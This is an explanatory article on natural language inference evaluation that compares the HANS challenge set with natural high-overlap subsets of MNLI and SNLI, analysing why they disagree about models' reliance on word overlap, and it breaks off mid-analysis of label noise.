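# Why constructed challenge sets and natural high-overlap subsets can disagree about a language model's robustness

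## What are the two kinds of test, and what are they meant to show?

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers use the task to measure how well language models understand sentences. Since at least 2018, some of them have suspected that models often reach the right label just by checking how many words the two sentences share.

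Researchers commonly test that suspicion in two ways. They can build sentence pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong label, or they can search an existing dataset for pairs that share many words and measure the model's accuracy on them. The same model can fail the first test and do well on the second, and most of the possible reasons involve how researchers make the two tests.

### The task and its data

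The instructions for crowd workers in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) include an example of each label. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", since the dogs may be old and there may be no stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because a dog cannot run and sit at once. The standard of proof is relaxed. Annotators for an early dataset were to accept an inference that was very probable but not certain, according to guidelines quoted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020).

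SNLI, the dataset collected with those instructions, has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more people then independently chose a label, and the majority label became the official one.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which used the same method on more varied text. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses. MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training.

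These workers were asked to write three hypotheses for each premise, not to trip up a model, and they seem to have found quick ways to write them. An easy way to write a true hypothesis is to copy the premise and leave words out. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found traces of this habit in SNLI, where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs but in only 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones.

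### A bad rule that ordinary accuracy cannot expose

Data of this kind make a faulty rule look accurate. The rule, known as the overlap heuristic, is that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The rule correctly predicts entailment. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still predicts entailment, but the prediction is wrong.

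A model would lose very little accuracy on SNLI by following the rule. The three labels are almost equally common, so the SNLI figures imply that the premise contains the whole hypothesis in about 3% of all pairs, and that about 96% of these are entailments. A model that answered "entailment" to every one of them would get about 13 pairs wrong in a test set of 10,000, too few to notice in its overall accuracy.

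MNLI also has few examples that contradict the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues found 261 in its training set, compared with 2,158 that support it. Training on MNLI therefore does little to discourage the heuristic, and a test set drawn from the same source has little power to detect it.

The correlation also appears outside these two datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a baseline that uses only overlap. It labels the pairs with the most overlap as entailment, the middle group as contradiction and the rest as neutral. Before any filtering, this baseline reached a weighted F1 score (an average that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 57%, compared with around 33% for random guessing among three labels.

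### Building a test that the rule must fail

Exposing the rule requires many counterexamples, meaning high-overlap pairs whose correct label is not entailment. Ordinary data contain very few, so McCoy and colleagues generated them. Their test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 pairs in which the premise includes all the words of the hypothesis.

HANS covers three versions of the heuristic. The lexical overlap heuristic is the rule already described, which ignores word order. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, the diagram of how words group into phrases. Each version is a special case of the one before, because a complete phrase or clause is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always consists of words from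 the premise. McCoy and colleagues still kept the groups of examples separate, so no lexical overlap example is also a subsequence of its premise, and no subsequence example is also a constituent.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The tourists by the actor recommended the authors. | The tourists recommended the authors. | Entailment |
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment |
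| Subsequence | Happy professors mentioned the lawyer. | Professors mentioned the lawyer. | Entailment |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist resigned. | The scientist resigned. | Non-entailment |
| Constituent | The president remembered that the actors performed. | The actors performed. | Entailment |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | Non-entailment |

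Each heuristic has ten templates, five on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one, and each template yields 1,000 pairs. The template in the fourth row of the table has a premise of the form "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and a hypothesis of the form "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. A program makes each pair by filling the slots with new words from lists. If it picks "managers" for N₁, "near" for P, "scientist" for N₂ and "resigned" for V, the premise is "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis is "The scientist resigned." The hypothesis repeats the last three words of the premise in order, so the subsequence heuristic gives entailment. But it was the managers who resigned, so the correct label is non-entailment. This label follows from the template, so no annotator has to supply it.

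Two controls limit other influences on a model's answers. The first keeps the sentences plausible. If the program turned "The student read the book" into "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because it is absurd, without comparing it to the premise. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "actor" that make sensible subjects and objects for the verbs they used, such as "saw" and "advised".

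The other control is for verbs that can be used in more than one pattern. The sentence "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail that the doctor believed the lawyer, but a model can learn this only if its training data includes "believed" followed by a whole clause. McCoy and colleagues used a verb only if it occurred at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each pattern the template needed.

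HANS has two labels where MNLI has three. McCoy and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into non-entailment because the two are hard to tell apart in these sentences. For example, the premise "The judge helped the actor" strictly leaves open the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge", which would make the pair neutral, but a reader would normally take the premise to suggest that the actor didn't help. A model trained on MNLI still picks one of its three labels, and the scorer counts either contradiction or neutral as non-entailment.

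### What happened in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They chose three for how they handle a sentence. DA treats it as an unordered bag of words, ESIM processes it as a sequence, and SPINN uses its parse tree. The fourth, BERT, was then state of the art and had been trained on a large body of general text before its fine-tuning (further training on one task) on MNLI. The table gives accuracies in percent. For the entailed pairs, it gives the range over the three heuristics.

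| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailed | Non-entailed, lexical overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The models were nearly perfect on entailed pairs, but nine of the twelve scores on non-entailed pairs were below 10%, where chance is 50%. A model that picked among its three labels at random would do better than 50% here, since two of the three count as non-entailment. The models answered "entailment" to almost everything, and confusion or random guessing would not produce such a lopsided result.

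The four models are long out of date, but researchers still use HANS. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT-base with ordinary training averages 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS as a whole and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS.

HANS is designed so that a model that follows the heuristic will fail the non-entailed pairs, but failing them doesn't prove that a model follows the heuristic. It might fail for some other reason, such as never having learned what a particular construction means. McCoy and colleagues were careful to describe the models' behaviour as consistent with the heuristics. Later users of the test have not always kept this distinction, which is central to the dispute over the natural subsets.

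### Selecting a test from existing data

A natural subset needs no new sentences. The researcher takes a labelled dataset and computes the overlap of every pair, which Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define as

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

that is, the number of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, divided by the number of words in the hypothesis. One of their SNLI examples has the premise "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball." The hypothesis is the same sentence with "women" in place of "men". Eleven of its twelve words occur in the premise, so the overlap is 11/12, or about 0.92, and the label is non-entailment.

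The next step is to set a threshold for high overlap. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) kept the pairs from the MNLI development set, which is labelled data held back from training, that had an overlap above 0.8. The basketball pair would be included. Rajaee and colleagues instead sorted SNLI into seven bins, from no overlap to full overlap, so a reader can see how accuracy changes across the whole scale.

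The last step is to report accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs, which is essential because overall accuracy can hide the heuristic. Among the SNLI pairs whose hypothesis lies wholly within the premise, a model that always answered "entailment" would score about 96% overall, but 100% on entailed pairs and 0% on non-entailed pairs. As in HANS, the relevant figure is therefore the accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

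Selecting a subset also takes little work. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) call such subsets "subpopulations" in *Robustness Gym*, a toolkit for evaluating language models, and point out that testing on them can reuse predictions the model has already made. Tests like HANS fall under their heading of "evaluation sets", which can take a great deal of manual work to create.

### What each method holds fixed

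The trade-off between the two methods predates the models. In *TSNLP*, the report of a European project that ended in 1996, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues wrote that purpose-built test suites offer control and systematic coverage, while collections of existing text reflect language as it naturally occurs. They regarded the two as complementary.

HANS keeps overlap complete in every pair, makes the two labels equally common, and uses verbs that are familiar from training. Since the words of the hypothesis never reveal the label, it depends on grammar, such as a passive, a relative clause, or a word like "unless" or "probably". Joshi and colleagues object that a test of this kind "inevitably introduces a new variable", because the model now has to understand the added construction as well as resist the overlap. McCoy and colleagues set a minimum frequency for their verbs but not for the constructions.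 The sentences can also be odd, such as "The tourists by the actor recommended the authors." The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes this as a general drawback of templates, which give researchers more control but less natural examples.

A natural subset has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its constructions are as common as they are in the full dataset, so they are no stranger than those in the model's training data. (The subset is only partly natural, since paid workers wrote the hypotheses to order.) But the researcher controls only the minimum overlap. A hypothesis may contain a word absent from the premise that settles the label, as "women" does in the basketball pair, or a negation that happens to go with contradiction throughout the dataset. Such clues are common. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses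 alone, and it still chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI. A model may therefore label a high-overlap pair correctly without comparing the two sentences.

The labels in the natural subsets are also less certain. HANS labels follow from the templates, whereas crowd workers judged the labels in SNLI and MNLI. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI's errors occur especially in its minority groups. Non-entailed pairs with full overlap are one of those groups, and there are so few of them that a handful of wrong labels can shift the score.

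## How far apart are the two verdicts, and what explanation was offered?

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on MNLI for three epochs (passes through the training data), then tested each on HANS and on the MNLI development pairs with an overlap above 0.8. One was BERT-base, which McCoy and colleagues had tried on HANS in 2019. The other was RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same type, pre-trained on much more text. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the gap is the accuracy on entailed pairs minus the accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

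| Model | Test | Entailed | Non-entailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2 | 12.9 | 86.3 |
| BERT-base | MNLI, overlap above 0.8 | 96.4 | 82.5 | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9 | 56.2 | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI, overlap above 0.8 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 3.5 |

A model that answered "entailment" to every pair would have a gap of 100 points, and a model that favoured neither answer would have a gap near zero. RoBERTa-large's gap is nearly 50 points on HANS and close to zero on the natural subset.

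Nearly all the disagreement comes from the non-entailed pairs. On entailed pairs, each model's scores on the two tests differ by less than three points, but on non-entailed pairs they differ by 37.4 points for RoBERTa-large and 69.6 for BERT-base. RoBERTa-large gets 43.8% of the non-entailed HANS pairs wrong and 6.4% of the natural ones, so its error rate is about seven times as high on HANS. Both tests rank RoBERTa-large ahead of BERT-base, but they give different estimates of how bad the problem is.

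Joshi and colleagues don't report how many natural pairs they used, how those pairs divide between the labels, or how much the scores vary between training runs. If only 50 of the natural pairs were non-entailed, the 95% margin of error on the score of 93.6% would be about 7 points, which is far too small to explain the main result, a difference of 37 points. But 50 pairs would be too few to distinguish the 3.5-point gap from a gap of zero or 10 points.

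Some models score poorly on natural subsets too. In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) also extracted high-overlap pairs from MNLI, with equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs. A BiLSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 76.3% overall but only 59.4% on the non-entailed half, which implies about 93% on the entailed half and a gap of about 34 points. The model chose among three labels, so some of its errors may be confusions between neutral and contradiction, but a bias towards predicting entailment can clearly show up on ordinary pairs. The small gap for RoBERTa-large is therefore partly due to the model itself.

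### Features to ignore and features to use

Researchers often call overlap a spurious feature, which suggests that a good model should ignore it. Joshi and colleagues argue that "spurious" covers two quite different situations.

The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would still be positive with any other director's name, so a model whose prediction depends on the name has learned something false. Negation, however, matters in an example from Joshi and colleagues, where the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". If "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be, so a model has to use the word, although it would be wrong to answer "contradiction" every time "not" appears.

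To make the difference exact, they borrow two quantities from the theory of causation, which Tian and Pearl (2013) explain in *Probabilities of Causation* using the example of a disease. The probability of necessity is the probability that a person who was exposed to a hazard and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that a healthy person who was never exposed would have fallen ill if exposed.

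In the version for text, X is a feature of the input, x is the value it has, and y is a label:

PN = p( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y, given X = x, Y = y and the rest of the text )

PS = p( Y(X = x) = y, given X ≠ x, Y ≠ y and the rest of the text )

Y(X = x) is the label the text would have if the feature were x and everything else stayed the same. For a text that has both the feature and the label, PN is the probability that replacing the feature with a random alternative that fits the context changes the label. For a text that has neither, PS is the probability that adding the feature makes the label appear.

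A feature's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) depend on the surrounding text, since a word can settle the label in one sentence and make no difference in another. Joshi and colleagues therefore average both values over contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and they admit that, read strictly, this makes almost every feature in language spurious, because some context can nearly always override a word. In practice, they treat a feature as spurious when its PS is low. A director's name also has a low PN, so it is irrelevant to the label, while negation has a low PS but a high PN, so it is necessary but not sufficient.

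### Why overlap is necessary but not sufficient

Word overlap belongs in the same category as negation. Joshi and colleagues show this with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", a hypothesis it entails, and four altered versions.

| Hypothesis | Words also in the premise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | 5 of 5 | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | 4 of 5 | Neutral |
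| The actor liked the doctor. | 4 of 5 | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | 4 of 5 | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | 4 of 5 | Entailment |

Each alteration swaps one shared word for a new one. Three of the four change the label. The fourth doesn't, because replacing "the" with "an" hardly affects the meaning. A randomly chosen replacement is much more likely to change the label, as "teacher" and "liked" do, than to be a near-synonym, so the probability of necessity is high.

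The same premise shows that overlap is not sufficient for entailment. It contains all five words of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. To apply the definition, we can start from the neutral hypothesis "The nurse paid the actor" and change "nurse" to "doctor". The overlap is now complete, but the hypothesis still doesn't follow. If we instead start from "The teacher paid the doctor" and change "teacher" to "actor", the new hypothesis is entailed. Whether raising the overlap produces an entailment therefore depends on which words are used and where they appear.

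Joshi and colleagues also roughly estimated the probability of necessity. They masked words in a random sample of 20 examples, had RoBERTa-large fill the blanks with different words, and labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.7 for overlap, 0.8 for negation and 0 for added punctuation. If all 20 examples bear on overlap, 0.7 means 14 changed labels, with a 95% margin from about 0.5 to 0.85. The estimate is therefore precise enough to distinguish overlap from punctuation, but not from negation. They did not estimate the probability of sufficiency, but argue that it is low because high-overlap pairs without entailment are easy to find or construct.

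"Necessary" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday speech. In one SNLI pair from the paper by Rajaee and colleagues, the premise "A couple sits in the grass" entails the hypothesis "People are outside", although the two sentences share no words. Someone who replaced shared words only with paraphrases could lower a pair's overlap to any level without changing its label. The estimate of 0.7 is high because random replacements are rarely paraphrases. I take it to mean that the label usually depends on the words that happen to be shared, so a model cannot do the task without comparing the words of the two sentences.

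Counting how often overlap and entailment go together in a dataset would not give these probabilities. Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone don't determine either quantity. Two assumptions would make them computable: that nothing influences both the feature and the label, and that adding the feature never removes the label. With x for having the feature and x′ for lacking it, the formulas are then

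PN = [P(y given x) − P(y given x′)] / P(y given x)

PS = [P(y given x) − P(y given x′)] / [1 − P(y given x′)]

In SNLI, about 96% of the pairs whose premise contains the whole hypothesis are entailments, compared with about 31% of the other pairs. Those figures give a PN of 0.68 and a PS of 0.94, which would make the overlap heuristic nearly a sound rule of inference if the first assumption held. It is false for these data because a worker who sets out to write a true sentence often copies the premise, so the worker's intention affects both the overlap and the label. In Joshi and colleagues' causal model, the writer's intent influences all the words, and some of the words also affect the label directly. Overlap and negation are linked to the label both through the writer's intent and directly.

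### Should a model depend on any single feature?

Some researchers would object to letting a model rely on such features. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language understanding task, because context can always reverse what the word suggests. On this view, no word in a good dataset would predict the label by itself.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examined the proposal with a toy language of short reviews. Half of the positive reviews say that the food "is delicious" and half that it "isn't disappointing", while the negative reviews are split evenly between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. Conversely, if the reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but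 replacing it with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged. A word's correlation with the sentiment therefore doesn't show whether changing the word would change the sentiment, and Eisenstein concludes that researchers can identify the dangerous correlations only by using knowledge of the task.

Overlap would still be relevant in a dataset balanced so that overlap no longer predicts the label, because replacing "actor" with "teacher" would still turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

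Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, turned the idea into a training method. For example, a rating such as "8/10" in a film review can mislead a classifier when the text is plainly negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They estimate how much a feature really changes the label, then train the classifier so that the feature changes its predictions by the same amount. If the estimated effect is zero, the classifier is trained to ignore the feature. On film reviews and toxic comments, their method had the highest overall accuracy of those they compared and reduced reliance on the misleading correlations. They didn't test it on overlap in NLI.

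Joshi and colleagues do have evidence about overlap itself. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI data in which overlap and the label were independent, then repeatedly deleted from the model's internal representation the information a simple classifier could use to detect overlap. After about 300 rounds, the classifier could no longer detect overlap well, and the model's accuracy on non-entailed high-overlap pairs fell sharply at the same point. Deleting the added punctuation in the same way did little harm. The drop suggests that overlap is not merely a distraction, because removing a distraction should have helped on those pairs, or at least not hurt.

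### Why a test of overlap must change something else

A model's reliance on an irrelevant feature is easy to test. Joshi and colleagues created such a feature by adding "!!" to the end of some MNLI hypotheses. A quarter of the examples had the marks, and 90% of those were neutral, so a model could learn to answer "neutral" whenever a hypothesis ended in "!!". A researcher can test for this by adding the marks to a pair, or deleting them, and checking whether the prediction changes. The words and the correct label stay the same, so any change in the prediction must be due to the marks.

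This procedure doesn't work for overlap. If a researcher changes "The actor paid the doctor" to "The teacher paid the doctor", the prediction should change because the correct label does. The overlap heuristic wrongly treats overlap as sufficient. To detect this, a researcher has to keep the overlap high and change the label.

The trouble is that the label can't change by itself. Write the correct label as a function of the overlap and of everything else in the pair:

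label = f(overlap, rest)

If two pairs have the same overlap but different labels, so that f(high, r₁) is entailment and f(high, r₂) is non-entailment, then r₁ and r₂ must differ. Something in r₂ keeps the hypothesis from following, such as a passive verb, the word "probably", or a reversal of subject and object. The model must also process that element to label the pair correctly.

Two models could fail on the same HANS example for different reasons. Given the premise "Probably the artists saw the authors" and the hypothesis "The artists saw the authors", one model follows the overlap heuristic. The other works out who did what to whom but ignores "probably" because it has never learned that the word makes a difference. Both answer "entailment", and both would score zero on a thousand pairs from this template. In the conference talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022), one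 of the paper's three authors, made the same criticism of constructed tests, saying that they mix up reliance on the spurious feature with a failure to use unfamiliar ones.

The argument applies to natural subsets too. Labelling the basketball pair from SNLI requires the knowledge that men are not women. The difference is that the element that decides the label is likely to be more familiar in the natural subset, because the MNLI development pairs resemble the training data. The score of 93.6% rules out the simple hypothesis that RoBERTa-large answers "entailment" whenever the overlap exceeds 0.8. It doesn't rule out that the model relies on overlap when the deciding element is unfamiliar.

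Even if this argument is correct, a model that fails HANS still has a fault. Joshi and colleagues describe two ways a model can misuse a necessary feature. It may give the feature too much weight because of a correlation in the training data, or it may never have learned how the feature combines with others, as when it doesn't understand double negation. The imaginary model that disregards "probably" has the second fault. Either fault can produce a low score, so we can't tell from the score alone which one the model has.

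### Balanced training on high-overlap pairs

If overlap interacts with the rest of the sentence, removing the correlation between overlap and label from the training data should not be enough for a model to perform equally well at every level of overlap. To test this, Joshi and colleagues sampled MNLI pairs with overlap above 0.8 and pairs with overlap below 0.2, with the three labels equally common in each group. They then trained RoBERTa-large on the high-overlap group alone and tested it on both.

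The model did much worse on the low-overlap pairs, especially the entailed ones, even though high overlap had not favoured any label during training. In the parallel punctuation experiment, accuracy hardly changed when a model trained on pairs with "!!" was tested on pairs without it.

Their explanation is that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. An entailed pair with high overlap may require knowing only that "the whole week" means the same as "the entire week". With low overlap, the model may have to infer from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" that "He stays in a cold place", which takes some knowledge of geography. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs gets little practice at this kind of inference.

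The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that the model may have learned a shortcut based on overlap despite the balanced labels. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels across the high-overlap group as a whole, but overlap still varies within it, from just above 0.8 to 1. If the non-entailed pairs in the group tend to contain one new word, as the basketball pair does, the model could learn that new words signal non-entailment. Low-overlap pairs consist mostly of new words, so this rule would cause the most errors on the entailed ones, which is where the model did worst.

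On either reading, a model can do well at one level of overlap and badly at another without having learned that high overlap means entailment. This makes it more plausible that a model could handle high-overlap pairs from MNLI but fail on HANS because it lacks the particular knowledge HANS requires. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, because it moves from high overlap to low, while both conflicting tests consist of high-overlap pairs.

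### Rare constructions as the proposed cause

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the missing knowledge is of constructions such as the passive voice and adverbs of probability, which they say are rare in MNLI but necessary for understanding the non-entailed HANS pairs. They conclude that the drop in performance "could also be attributed to unseen features", so researchers should be careful about inferring the size of a problem from a challenge set. They don't count the constructions in MNLI or report which HANS templates RoBERTa-large failed.

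They point to McCoy and colleagues' uneven results across templates as another sign that such scores are unreliable. In 2019, BERT recognised half of the time that sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" do not entail "The senators ran". It scored 39% on non-entailed pairs with a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists", and zero on several other templates. If BERT had applied a single rule without exception, it would have scored zero on all of them, so it was evidently sensitive to only some of the added constructions.

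But the proposed explanation doesn't fit all of the breakdown. Passives and adverbs account for only two of the fifteen non-entailed templates. BERT scored 0% on the passives and 8% on the adverbs, which fits the explanation, but it also scored 0% on pairs like "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", which are plain active sentences with no unusual grammar. McCoy and colleagues add that BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information but didn't apply it to inference.

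Two sentences with the same words in reversed roles may well seldom appear together in MNLI. But if "rare construction" refers to that pairing, it means little more than "rare kind of counterexample", and McCoy and colleagues had already proposed that models adopt the heuristic because counterexamples are rare. The explanation is an alternative to theirs only where the grammar itself is unfamiliar.

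Even for those templates, the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity, because HANS and the natural subset differ in several other ways, including sentence length. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) attributes its classifier's low HANS scores to a mismatch with the training data, where sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the two sentences in a pair share only one or two. HANS sentences are shorter, and nearly all of their tokens overlap.

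HANS is also harder for people. McCoy and colleagues found that crowd workers labelled 76% of a sample correctly, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But difficulty alone would not explain the pattern of the models' errors, because the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while RoBERTa-large scored 99.9% on entailed pairs and 56.2% on non-entailed pairs.

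The amount of overlap also differs, since only HANS requires it to be complete. This could matter a great deal. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs without entailment was 83.0% when overlap was at least 0.8 but not complete, and 13.3% when it was complete.

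## Do the two tests contain the same amount of overlap and the same clues?

Researchers describe both tests as high-overlap, but HANS requires complete overlap, while the natural subset that Joshi and colleagues took from MNLI requires more than 80%. The lower threshold often leaves room for a single non-overlapping word that determines the label.

### What a threshold of 0.8 lets in

Suppose a hypothesis has n words, and k of them are new, meaning that they don't occur in the premise. The pair enters the natural subset if

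(n − k) / n > 0.8, or equivalently k < n/5.

| Words in the hypothesis | New words allowed above 0.8 | New words allowed in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11–15 | 2 | 0 |
| 16–20 | 3 | 0 |

A single new word can determine the label. In the basketball pair from SNLI, "women" replaces "men" in a twelve-word sentence, and a model can reject the hypothesis by comparing those two words. The model still has to assess the replacement, because many new words don't rule out entailment. Rajaee and colleagues print another SNLI pair with the premise "A woman in a blue shirt and green hat looks up at the camera". The hypothesis replaces "in" with "wearing" and drops "up", and the label is entailment.

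With full overlap, there is no new word to judge. In a third SNLI pair, the premise is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis is "The young man is giving the old man a hug." The premise contains both "young" and "man", but "young" describes the lady. To work out that the hypothesis doesn't follow, a model has to track which adjective goes with which noun. Pairs with one new word therefore tend to test knowledge of word meanings, while fully overlapping pairs mostly test knowledge of sentence structure.

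Judging a single changed word was once hard for models too. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (Kim, Malon and Kadav, 2018) cites an experiment by Glockner and colleagues on which many NLI systems of the time did poorly. Each hypothesis was identical to its premise except for one word, replaced with a synonym, an opposite or another related word. Later models are much better at this, so a natural subset that allows new words has become an easier test.

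### Shorter sentences in HANS

The allowance grows with the length of the hypothesis, and HANS hypotheses are very short. McCoy and colleagues print one example for each of the 15 non-entailed templates. The hypotheses in these examples have three to six words (4.8 on average), and the premises have five to eleven (8 on average). Only one of the 15 hypotheses is long enough to include a new word and still have an overlap above 0.8. At these lengths, a threshold of 0.8 would almost require full overlap.

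Natural premises are much longer than constructed ones. Williams and colleagues report that premises average 22.3 words in MNLI and 14.1 in SNLI. Within MNLI, the average ranges from 14.4 words in fiction to 28.3 in a collection of short posts about linguistics.

The usual measure of overlap doesn't reflect this difference, because it is the fraction of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. If a 22-word premise contains all eight words of a hypothesis, the overlap is 1, even though the premise has 14 other words. The overlap is also 1 in the HANS pair "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", where the premise has no other words. A long premise is also more likely to contain common words such as "the" and "of" by chance, so some of the overlap in natural pairs may not come from copying.

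Sentence length could itself affect a model's accuracy. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data and tested it on sentences from another research group. Accuracy rose dramatically on the short sentences but only modestly on the long ones, which they attribute to most HANS sentences being short. But short sentences alone can't explain the failure on HANS, because its entailed pairs are just as short and models label nearly all of them correctly. Length also doesn't explain why models wrongly label the other pairs "entailment".

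### Accuracy at each level of overlap

Unlike Joshi and colleagues, Rajaee and colleagues separated full overlap from high but partial overlap in their SNLI experiment. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI for three epochs and repeated the training three times with different random seeds. They then merged SNLI's training, development and test sets into one test set and sorted its pairs into seven bins. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

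| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 up to 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 up to 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 up to 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 up to 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

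RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed pairs stays between 84% and 96% in the lower six bins, then falls by 75 points at full overlap. BERT's accuracy declines slowly as overlap increases, then falls by 70 points. The decline would be smoother if the models became gradually more likely to answer "entailment" as the proportion of shared words rose. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the familiar overlap bias exists only at full overlap, which is the only level that HANS tests.

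The entailed pairs show the opposite bias. BERT recognises nearly all of them at full overlap but only 55.5% when the overlap is below 0.2. Both models seem to treat new words as evidence against entailment, which would help them on non-entailed pairs in every bin except the top one. But they still recognise more than 90% of the entailed pairs in the bin just below full overlap, so they don't reject a hypothesis just because it contains a new word.

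Crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses without templates and without trying to defeat a model, yet the models fail at full overlap much as they do on HANS. They score even lower than on the non-entailed half of HANS, where the same BERT models averaged 29.3% and the same RoBERTa models 48.2%. Template construction alone therefore can't explain the failure on HANS, unless the failure on SNLI has a different cause.

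Just below full overlap, the label often depends on a new word in the hypothesis. At full overlap there are no new words, so the label has to depend on word order, grammar or a word that the hypothesis leaves out. Because of this change, the fall at full overlap doesn't prove that complete overlap itself triggers the wrong answer.

### Could wrong labels explain the fall?

Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI is especially noisy in minority groups such as fully overlapping pairs without entailment. Full overlap occurs in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs and 0.2% of the others, or roughly 16,700 and 760 pairs. If workers had mislabeled just 1% of the larger group as non-entailment, about 170 false counterexamples would have ended up in the smaller one. A model that correctly answered "entailment" for those pairs would be marked wrong.

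We can calculate how much noise would explain the whole fall. Suppose that BERT is really as accurate on genuine counterexamples at full overlap as it is in the next bin, 83.0%. Suppose also that it treats the wrongly labelled pairs like other entailed pairs, so that it gives the official "non-entailment" label to only 0.3% of them. If w is the share of wrong labels, then

83.0 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 13.3

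and w is 0.84. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives 0.81. More than four fifths of the labels in the group would have to be wrong.

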